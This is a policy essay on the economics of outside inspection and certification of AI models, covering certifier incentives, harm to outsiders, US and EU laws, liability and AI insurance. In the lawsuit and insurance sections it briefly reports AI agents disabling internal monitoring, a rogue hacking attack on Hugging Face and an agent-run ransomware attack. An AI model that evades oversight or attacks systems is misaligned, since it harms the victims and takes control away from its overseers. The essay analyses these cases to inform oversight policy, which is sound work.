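So far the inspector has reported every result. Some auditors who depend on their clients' fees lie, but even an inspector who never lies can choose how much to report. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that learns the quality of each seller's product and then decides what to tell buyers. The paper shows that, in some cases, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. The certifier can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

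A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose developers have already built models whose values to buyers are spread evenly from 20 to 100. The certifier gives every model the same certificate, which means only that the model is worth at least 20. Buyers value a certified model at the average, 60. If they assume the worst about a model without a certificate, they offer 20 for it. Every developer will then pay up to 40 for the certificate, even though it tells buyers nothing new.

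Now suppose the certifier publishes each model's exact value instead. Developers with poor models no longer have a reason to pay. The most profitable fee is 20, which only the better half of developers will accept. The certifier's revenue therefore averages 10 per developer, compared with 40 for the vague certificate, which developers with poor models also buy.

Some familiar labels follow the same pattern. According to *Coarse Grades*, pass-or-fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep exact test results confidential. The voluntary US Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, which is compulsory for large appliances, gives the expected energy cost.

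Lizzeri's result is limited in an important way because it assumes that sellers' quality is fixed, whereas AI developers can decide how much to spend on safety. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) explains that sellers have a reason to invest in quality only if the certifier reveals some information. A certificate that every developer gets would give them no such reason, so there would be fewer safe models to certify.

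Lizzeri also finds that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. AI developers can't yet count on much competition for the hardest tests, as their shared reliance on Irregular showed. Until there are more certifiers, buyers who want to learn from a test should ask for its methods and results, because a certifier can profit from a certificate that reveals little.

### Harm to people outside the sale

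In the example, only buyers lose from an unsafe model. Suppose each unsafe model also causes an expected harm of 50 to outsiders. The model costs 10 to make and is worth 20 to its buyer, so each sale leaves the world worse off by 40. But the buyer doesn't bear the harm to outsiders and will still pay 20, so a careless developer who fails the inspection sells the model anyway, without a certificate. Inspection has brought the careful developers back into the market without removing any unsafe models.

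Harm to outsiders also distorts the choice of tests. For example, a test of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons might cost 5 per model and, by leading the developer to fix the problems it finds, prevent an expected harm of 1 to the buyer and 50 to everybody else. The buyer will pay at most 1, so nobody runs the test, even though it would prevent about ten times as much harm as it costs. More generally, a test that costs c and saves the buyer b and outsiders e is worth running whenever b + e is greater than c, but the buyer will pay for it only when b alone is greater than c. For catastrophic hazards, e may be many times larger than b.

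The outsiders are unlikely to pay for the test, because each bears a tiny part of the risk and would benefit just as much if somebody else paid. The same difficulty affects politics. Dranove and Jin report the political scientist James Q. Wilson's argument that compulsory disclosure laws are hard to pass because their benefits are spread over millions of consumers while their costs fall on a few highly motivated sellers. Scandals sometimes overcome this, as when Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, which described the meat-packing industry, helped bring about the US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906.

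Developers won't completely ignore harm to outsiders. Their staff don't want to cause a pandemic, liability could make them pay for some of the damage, and the law could require testing whether or not customers want it. Without liability or a legal requirement, though, the voluntary market would be a misleading measure of the testing society needs, because customers will mostly pay for tests of things that hurt them, such as leaked data and faulty code.

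### Reputation, insiders and large customers

Large developers have valuable reputations to protect, which may already discipline them. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) studies how the threat of losing repeat business can make sellers keep their promises. *Qualitative Information, Reputation, and Monopolistic Competition* (Darby, 1975) describes how a firm builds a reputation by selling high-quality goods at the price of ordinary ones, at a loss, until enough customers expect the quality and will pay extra for it. The firm would lose that investment if it started to cheat.

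Data from eBay's British site suggest that a good record can partly replace a certificate. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, found that a "top rated seller" badge increased demand more for sellers with shorter records. If the AI market works the same way, certificates will be worth most to new developers and least to famous ones, which outsiders may most want inspected.

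But an eBay customer knows whether the parcel arrived and what was in it. Darby's account also relies on buyers being able to judge what they got, and with a credence good they can't. In the worked example, a developer saves 60 per model by being careless. If customers have a 5% chance of finding out, honesty is more profitable only when the developer has more than 1,200 in future profit at stake. A big company may well have that much to lose, so reputation should work fairly well against faults that customers often notice. It is much weaker against rare or well-hidden faults. Companies also share part of their reputation with rivals. Akerlof observes that when buyers judge a seller by the average of its group, most of the return on good quality goes to the group, so each seller has less reason to provide it.

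Another objection is that in-house testers know more than any outsider. They have watched the model train and don't have to negotiate for access to its code and data. This is a good reason for developers to do most of their own testing, but it doesn't help them convince anyone else. In the worked example, every developer knows exactly how safe its model is, and the careful ones leave the market anyway because buyers have no reason to believe them.

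A developer may also fail to use what its own staff know. Brundage and colleagues warn that safety teams may be pressured to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date, and that members of close-knit teams may not voice their doubts. They add that an inspector who works with several developers can compare them and pass on good practices. Still, the objection is partly right. An inspector who sees too little will have a high false-pass rate, and her certificate could be less useful than an insider's detailed account. The UK government reports that companies may withhold information to protect commercial secrets, and may fear sharing too much when they are unsure what an inspector needs.

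Large customers may not need to rely on the developer's word or an inspector's, since a bank or a defence ministry can hire its own testers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer agree that a customer who can make his own diagnosis may not have a credence-good problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Knowledgeable customers may also help smaller ones, who benefit if a bank finds a fault in a model they all use and gets it fixed.

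However, the Swiss doctors' knowledge evidently didn't help other patients, and a bank has little reason to publish what it finds. Separate testing is also wasteful. If 50 customers each spend 2 to answer the same question, they spend 100 in total, when one shared inspection might answer it for 5 or 10. Dranove and Jin argue that systematic disclosure is attractive when its total value to consumers is large compared with the cost of collecting the information. Customers would still have to test what is specific to them, such as how a model handles a bank's own records.

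Customers can also test only the models a developer lets them use, which excludes internal models like the main one behind the Hugging Face break-in. A bank that tests a model for its own purposes has no more reason than any other buyer to pay to find out how the model could harm people who aren't its customers.

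## Laws and public pledges that call for outside inspection

Customers won't pay much for tests that mainly protect other people, but a law can make developers pay for them. By December 2026, few laws did. American state laws mostly covered what developers must publish and who may sell AI audits. The strongest requirements to allow outside inspection had not yet taken effect or were still proposals.

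Several of these laws and proposals apply to "large frontier developers". California defines these as companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Instrument | Status | Who must let an inspector in | Standard for the inspection | Legal consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nobody | None, but developers must publish their own safety frameworks | Up to $1 million per violation |
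| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Developers of the most capable models, if they signed the code of practice | The code | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Enacted, starting in December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of some systems, mainly biometric ones and AI in regulated products | The Act's requirements | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
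| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature passed it in May 2026, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | The law's own requirements | State officials can read the audit |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted, with compulsory registration of auditors from 2029 | Nobody | Existing standards and the inspector's own methods | Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration |
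| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Large frontier developers, twice a year | The law's requirements, and whether the developer's framework is adequate | Referral to the US Attorney General |
| California's November 2026 report | Recommendation | AI companies, at every stage of development | Baseline standards set by the state | Inspectors could lose their licences |
| September pledges and White House Accord | Voluntary | Companies that made the promise | Whatever the company and inspector agree | None |

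### Duties already in force

SB 53 is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model before release. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including false statements about compliance. That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in this category, so the penalty alone is unlikely to change much.

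SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check what the developer publishes. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire an auditor each year to assess whether they followed their own safety policies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for legislators. The Attorney General would have received the results. Without such an auditor, the state has to find out for itself whether a company's account is true, which can be hard, as OpenAI's disputed count of its own incidents shows.

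The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places extra requirements on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate these models and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't. The Act allows developers to do the evaluation themselves. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the models as well.

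A company doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and couldn't find one. The second exception is reasonable, but it means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the duty to use them. The Act partly makes up for this by letting a scientific panel of independent experts warn the Commission about a dangerous model. The Commission can then evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so.

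The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants. These systems need a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on sale. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider does this assessment itself, which limits the market for outside inspectors. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

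### An annual audit in Illinois

Illinois SB 315 largely copies California's SB 53 but also requires outside audits. From 2028, large frontier developers would have to hire a third-party auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs. By July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign the bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported it.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explain any important deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The report must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, while the developer gives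 the public a high-level summary.

The law requires a company to write a framework and follow it, so the developer sets most of the standard and an auditor mainly checks whether the company did what it said. Suppose a framework requires a biology test before every release. The auditor can establish that staff ran the test, that nobody left out an unwelcome result, and that someone had the power to stop the release. But if the test consists of easy textbook questions, the company could comply fully and still know little about the danger. In the terms used earlier, the law requires an audit, with some verification, but not an independent evaluation of the model.

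It also requires developers to be audited, but not to pass. A bad report would give state officials a list of a careless developer's failings, which is a real deterrent, but the audit itself doesn't stop the developer from selling the model. This is much weaker than the rule for aircraft, which can't carry passengers until a regulator has approved the design.

### How SB 813 lost its reward for certification

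California tried a different approach with SB 813, which at first offered developers a reward for seeking inspection. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill began in February 2025 as a proposal about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each version, shows how its replacement changed:

- The first AI version let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate was an "affirmative defence" to a lawsuit, so a developer that proved it had one could avoid liability.
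- The next version replaced this with a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. A court would start by assuming that the developer had been careful, and the injured person would have to show otherwise. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of the companion bill, shows that this was still the plan in July 2025.
- By the time the state Senate passed the bill in January 2026, the presumption had gone. A new state commission would designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), but their approval carried no special weight in court.
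- The final version also dropped the commission. It gives the work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, and says that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

A hypothetical lawsuit shows how weakening the legal protection reduced the incentive to seek certification. Suppose somebody sues a developer for $100 million. Without a certificate, a careful developer has a 10% chance of losing and a careless one has a 60% chance, so their expected losses are $10 million and $60 million. Under the affirmative defence, a certificate would save them the whole amount. If the presumption halved the claimant's chances, a certificate would be worth $5 million to the careful developer and $30 million to the careless one. If an audit that is merely "relevant" cut the claimant's chances by a tenth, it would be worth $1 million and $6 million. At a price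 of $4 million, the careful developer would buy a certificate under the affirmative defence or the presumption, but not under the final version.

However, in every version the careless developer gains more, because it has more to lose in court. With the presumption, it would be worth applying even if its chance of passing were only 14%. A legal shield would therefore have brought inspectors plenty of customers, but the keenest would often have been the ones they ought to fail, and any mistaken pass would have made it harder for victims to get compensation. The presumption was better than the affirmative defence in this respect, since a claimant with good evidence of carelessness could overcome it. (For the same reason, the example probably exaggerates what a careless developer would gain from the presumption.)

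Dropping the shield was probably right while nobody knew how often certifiers would pass unsafe models, but it left SB 813 with little to offer developers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm's guide, calls the final wording unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit can also hurt a developer in court, because the companion law, AB 1405, requires audit reports to cover deficiencies and how to fix them. A developer that commissions an audit and ignores its advice may be creating evidence against itself. This gives developers a reason to fix the problems an auditor finds, but also a reason not to commission an audit.

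### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills on 9 September 2026. The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI in California. The law creates a credential for inspectors, but demand for their services has to come from elsewhere.

To become an IVO, an inspector must show expertise in assessing AI risks and propose the benchmarks and methods it will use. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but its fees can't depend on the result. The agency can suspend an IVO for misleading reports, conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses. The July version required the commission to set its own safety standards, but the law doesn't require the agency to do so.

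AB 1405 is stricter, but its rules bind auditors rather than developers. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. An auditor can't check its own earlier work or take an assignment if it has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it must keep its reports for ten years. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the state Attorney General. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

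An audit is covered if it assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows the framework it published under SB 53 seems to qualify, but testing whether a model can help someone make a virus may well not, because that examines the model rather than the company's controls. If so, the registration rules will cover the work of the accounting firms better than that of METR or SecureBio.

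California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, requires independent child-safety audits of companies that operate companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. These audits address risks to the companies' own users. There was still no equivalent requirement for catastrophic risks to outsiders, where the economic case for compulsory audits is strongest.

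### The November report

On 18 September Newsom ordered the state to move faster. His order requires the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and to complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Newsom also asked for recommendations on stronger measures, which the state published on 18 November.

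The report's recommendations would make California's optional system compulsory. The accompanying announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), says the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The requirement would cover internal models, like the main one behind the Hugging Face attack.

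CalMatters describes three further proposals that would affect inspectors directly. The state would license inspectors, could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or lacked expertise, and would consider assigning inspectors to companies so that developers could no longer choose their own. The report calls for licences but only suggests considering assignment, although a licence does little about an inspector's wish to be hired again.

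The third proposal is a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors, which would fund CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project. This is an odd way to raise money because it taxes something the state wants more of. While inspection is voluntary, the surcharge would deter some developers. If inspection became compulsory, companies could still reduce the surcharge by choosing a shallower inspection. For example, with a 10% surcharge, buying a $2 million inspection instead of a $5 million one would save $3.3 million instead of $3 million. The effect is small, but a charge based on revenue or computing power would raise money without creating this incentive.

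The report's support for licensed private inspectors isn't surprising, because Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised on it, has long argued for them. Its proposals need legislation, which California's lawmakers could introduce from 7 December, but Newsom is leaving office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quotes doesn't mention inspection.

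### Washington's proposals and the companies' promises

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal version of the same idea. Under the draft, CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute, would license IVOs, and every large frontier developer would have to hire one twice a year. The developer would have to provide unredacted documents and access to its staff. CAISI would review the results and could refer problems to the US Attorney General.

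The most important difference from Illinois is that the IVO would assess whether the developer's framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer complies with the law. An inspector could therefore object to a biology test of easy textbook questions, even if the company ran it as promised. This makes the inspection more useful but also more dependent on the inspector's judgement, which is a good reason for the draft to include licensing and rules on conflicts of interest.

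A discussion draft has no legal force. The House also has a numbered bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), but any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced.

Anthropic has called for a stricter law than Illinois's. In 2024 it expected that the law would eventually require outside testing, but thought governments and companies needed to experiment first. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its safety tests, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give developers six months after a law passed to start working with an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's own risk report. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a mandate, since a company that already pays for outside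 testing loses less from it than a rival that doesn't. But the proposal is also a substantial concession, because it would let the government stop Anthropic's own products.

Companies can act without waiting for Congress. On 12 September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The White House Accord, which is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, followed on 29 September and promises an outside auditor or evaluator.

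These promises led to some action. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture that same month, and OpenAI signed its agreements with four evaluators in November. A pledge can also make it embarrassing for a company to stop outside inspections. The main weakness of pledges is that they are least binding on the companies that most need inspecting, because a careless developer can decline to sign, or sign and then hire the least demanding inspector it can find.

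### Objections to compulsory inspection

Compulsory inspection may encourage companies to do the minimum, because a developer who knows what the auditor will check has good reason to do little beyond that. The Illinois law encourages this by letting each developer write much of its own standard. The July version of SB 813 tried to address the problem with two levels, a minimum standard for complying with the law and an advanced one for developers who wanted credit for going further, but the final version has neither. Still, a minimum is worth having if some developers currently fall below it, and a voluntary scheme may never reach those developers. The objection supports inspecting the adequacy of a company's safety work, as the federal draft would, more than it supports leaving inspection optional.

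State laws may also conflict. TechNet, a trade association, told California's legislature that Ohio was considering its own IVO scheme and Connecticut a pilot programme, and that developers could face incompatible "best practices". PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, reports that Virginia ordered a study of the idea. So far the conflict is mostly hypothetical. Illinois copied most of its law from California, and SB 813 directs the agency to accept audits done for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. The cost would fall on a small number of companies with revenue above $500 million, which can afford some duplicated paperwork. TechNet's objection would be much stronger if ten states each required their own tests of the same model, because there are too few good testers to do the work ten times. A single federal standard would be better than that, provided it required at least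 as much as the states do.

Tests written into law can go out of date. A statute that listed particular biology questions in 2026 might be useless by 2028 if every model could answer them or developers had trained their models on the list. The American laws described here all avoid this problem by leaving the choice of tests to developers, agencies or inspectors. SB 813 goes furthest by having each IVO propose its own methods. This keeps the tests current, but two IVOs could reach different verdicts on the same model, and a developer could choose the more lenient one.

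The laws are more rigid about which companies they cover. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, although better training methods may make smaller models just as dangerous. When Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he similarly warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Letting an agency revise the threshold every year would help.

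Industry groups also say the inspectors aren't ready. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, who opposed AB 1405, called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked agreed procedures, professional rules and enough resources. They have a point, because Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is little general agreement about how to audit a frontier model. Still, firms have little reason to train auditors if nobody has to buy audits, and Oakland Privacy, which supported AB 1405, argued that people move into new markets to fill the gap. Announcing the duty a year or two before it starts, as Illinois has done, seems a sensible compromise. For frontier developers in the United States, 2027 looks more likely to be the year when agencies write the rules than "the year of the AI audit", which Justine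 Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) it would be.

The Trump administration's preference for self-policing is a bigger obstacle than any of these arguments. The best argument for self-policing is speed. SB 813 took more than 18 months to become law and will produce its first IVO in 2027 at the earliest, whereas Anthropic had a partner for embedded evaluation within weeks of Amodei's pledge. Companies can also change a private agreement as soon as they see it isn't working. But that flexibility also lets a company narrow an inspection when it expects bad results, and voluntary pledges don't cover developers who haven't made them.

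The administration's view also matters to the states, because Congress can override their laws. A Republican-backed budget bill in June 2025 would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*). The Senate removed the ban, but a later Congress could try again before Illinois's first audits begin. An inspection firm deciding whether to hire staff in 2027 therefore has to consider the chance that its customers will no longer be legally required to have inspections.

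## Liability, insurance and customers as sources of demand

A developer with no legal duty to have its systems inspected may still buy an inspection to defend itself in court, get insurance or satisfy a customer. These motives already create some demand for inspection, but mostly for everyday failures, such as a customer-service agent promising the wrong refund. They create much less demand for inspection of catastrophic hazards, where the harm could exceed what a developer or its insurer could pay.

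### An inspection report as evidence

People who sue a company for negligence must show that it took too little care. US courts can use the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. For example, a developer was careless if it skipped a $1 million test that would have removed a 5% chance of a $100 million loss, because the expected loss was $5 million. An inspection report can help a developer show that it looked for such dangers and fixed what it found.

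Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expect that a certificate will almost never decide a US negligence case, although the records behind it could help the defence. They also expect American courts to pay more attention to NIST's risk management framework than to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Trout and two co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that maintains its own certification standard for AI agents, which makes their doubts about certificates more credible than their support for them.

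A report can also hurt a developer by showing that the developer knew about faults. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress findings to avoid creating proof of negligence.

A hypothetical example shows why a developer might prefer not to look for faults in its model. Suppose a model has a fault with a 10% chance of causing $500 million of harm, and fixing it would cost $30 million. If nobody has documented the fault, the victims have a 40% chance of winning in court, so the developer's expected loss is $20 million. If an inspector has documented it and the developer has done nothing, the victims have a 90% chance of winning, and the expected loss is $45 million. A developer that knows about the fault will therefore fix it. But a developer that doesn't know is better off not finding out, because its expected loss of $20 million is less than the cost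 of the repair. Everyone else is worse off, because the repair would prevent $50 million of expected harm.

Courts could change the developer's calculation by treating a failure to test as carelessness. If the victims of an untested model had an 80% chance of winning, a developer that didn't test could expect to pay $40 million, and would do better to find the fault and fix it. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was, would raise that to the full $50 million. The developer would then have less use for a report as a legal defence and more reason to use it to prevent the harm.

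Florida's June 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT includes claims of both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general accuses OpenAI of having "ignored internal and external safety warnings". An inspector's findings could count as such warnings.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on different laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering the public and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices.

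OpenAI is already using outside scrutiny in its defence, with its spokesperson citing an independent report that the company had commissioned and published, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Because that report came after the attack, it may show that OpenAI responded responsibly, but it can't show that OpenAI was careful beforehand. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, as L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. An independent inspection of that environment in June would have been much better evidence, supporting California if it described the flaw and OpenAI if it found none.

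Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including two described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that disclosing such problems is legally risky. Withholding information is risky too, because the state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than "a smattering of publicly available information". A developer that keeps an inspector's report private may still have to hand it over.

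The fines are unlikely to deter anyone. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the fines would total $200,000, although it could count them differently. Bonta's other demands matter more. He wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he challenges and to install monitoring systems and secure test environments. A judge who ordered such changes might also want an outsider to check them.

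Even if lawsuits succeed, they give developers too little reason to prevent the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $50 million, so it has a financial reason to spend at most a twentieth of what prevention is worth. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that a company may take less care if it expects a government bailout.

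### How an insurer prices an AI agent

Insurers face adverse selection, because if everyone pays the same premium, the riskiest companies are the most eager to buy insurance. Once insured, a company also has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers often rely on questionnaires, but applicants give wrong answers, sometimes deliberately. An inspection gives the insurer better information.

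Trout and colleagues propose a formula for the premium. The insurer multiplies the average cost of a failure by its probability and by how much the customer uses the system. It then adjusts the result for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk that many customers will claim at once, and divides by one minus its profit margin.

In a hypothetical example, a bank insures an agent that handles 100,000 conversations a year. Tests suggest that the agent makes a serious mistake in one conversation in 1,000, at an average cost of $500, so the expected loss is $50,000 a year. The insurer multiplies this by 1.5 because the customer is a bank and by 1.2 for the risk of simultaneous claims, giving $90,000. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $100,000. If an inspector found a fault whose repair halved the error rate, the premium would fall to $50,000, so the bank would gain if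 the inspection and repair together cost less than $50,000 a year. In existing insurance markets, Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% for cyber customers with excellent security, and differences of up to about 40% in nuclear premiums depending on what the insurers' engineers find.

Tests reveal much less about rare, expensive failures. Suppose the same agent also had a one-in-a-million chance per conversation of causing a $50 million loss. This would add $5 million a year to the expected loss, 100 times as much as the ordinary mistakes do. But 5,000 simulated conversations of the usual kind would have only about a 0.5% chance of revealing it. Testers can improve their chances of finding the worst failures by trying to cause them, but they still won't know how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

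### What insurers sell and what they exclude

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls on matters such as security, reliability and privacy. Companies must pass technical tests every three months and a full audit every year to keep the certificate. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company with an insurance policy based on the standard. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports that certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other difficult situations, and that the policy can cover mistakes such as giving a customer incorrect information. This is a clear case of insurance creating demand for inspection, though the account comes from the company selling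 the certificate.

Armilla, another specialist insurer, tests models for weaknesses before covering them and refuses to cover some uses, including medical diagnosis, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers both companies that design models and companies that use them. Trout and colleagues put the highest current policy limits at $50 million, a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest business users will need.

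Many other insurers are pulling back from covering AI. Since January 2026, standard US wording has let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed exclusions of their own. Most of insurers' AI risk still comes from older policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call "silent" coverage. Trout and colleagues estimate that such policies account for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some people in the industry consider warnings about this exposure overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

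Insurance creates demand for AI testing mainly through policies that cover AI explicitly. Insurers have little reason to ask for tests if they exclude AI or don't realize they cover it, which is known as silent coverage. Even explicit policies may cover less than they seem to. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used insurers' public statements to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They warn that far fewer threats would count as covered if they had required evidence from the contracts themselves.

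### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

Insurers usually estimate a risk from past claims, but they have no claims from AI catastrophes yet. Even data on ordinary failures go out of date quickly, because customers keep switching to new models.

Claims may also arrive together. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim this year. It expects to pay $100 million. If the claims are independent, reserves of $200 million will be enough more than 99.8% of the time. If instead all the customers use the same model and a single fault would trigger every claim, the expected loss is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion, and its reserves would cover only 2% of that. Many customers could well share a model, since Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of business use. Agents can also spread losses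 by attacking many companies with the same weakness. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, describe a ransomware attack that the security firm Sysdig attributes entirely to an AI agent, which got in through a known flaw and passwords nobody had changed.

Finally, the loss may be larger than the insurer's capital. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could survive AI disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, they put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. Like the developer in the earlier example, an insurer that expects to go bankrupt in a pandemic has little financial reason to care how far the losses exceed its capital.

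Insurers respond with low coverage limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues advise them, for now, to exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model. AIUC-1 likewise has no controls for the companies that supply those models. This is sensible for an insurer, but it means a bank might pay for a thorough inspection of its own agent while nobody pays to inspect the underlying model, which thousands of other companies also use.

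### Whether insurers will act as regulators

The best argument that insurers will regulate AI is that they lose money when their customers cause harm, whereas a paid inspector who misses a fault may lose nothing. Insurers can also refuse reckless applicants, charge careless ones more, and change their requirements without waiting for a legislature. Nuclear insurance suggests that this can work even with little loss history. Trout and colleagues report that insurers were rating nuclear incidents remarkably accurately by the 1970s, and credit this partly to the insurers' own engineers and extensive site inspections. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), argues that insurers could regulate catastrophic AI risk more effectively than public institutions currently can.

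The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. Trout and colleagues find that the best quarter of the large US cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums than the rest, and that the gap between the best and worst quarters grew during the ransomware surge of 2020. They infer that careful insurers reduce losses. However, they ranked the insurers by the same payout figures they then compared, so luck alone would have produced a gap, and a bad year would have widened it. They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy. The survey is more encouraging, but businesses that buy insurance may be more careful to begin with.

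Sceptics reply that insurers often find it easier to compete on price than to make their customers safer. Trout summarises cases collected by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, among others. In these cases, insurers underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Safety research also helps an insurer's rivals, so each insurer has a reason to leave it to others. And an insurer can exclude a difficult risk from its coverage, which a regulator can't do.

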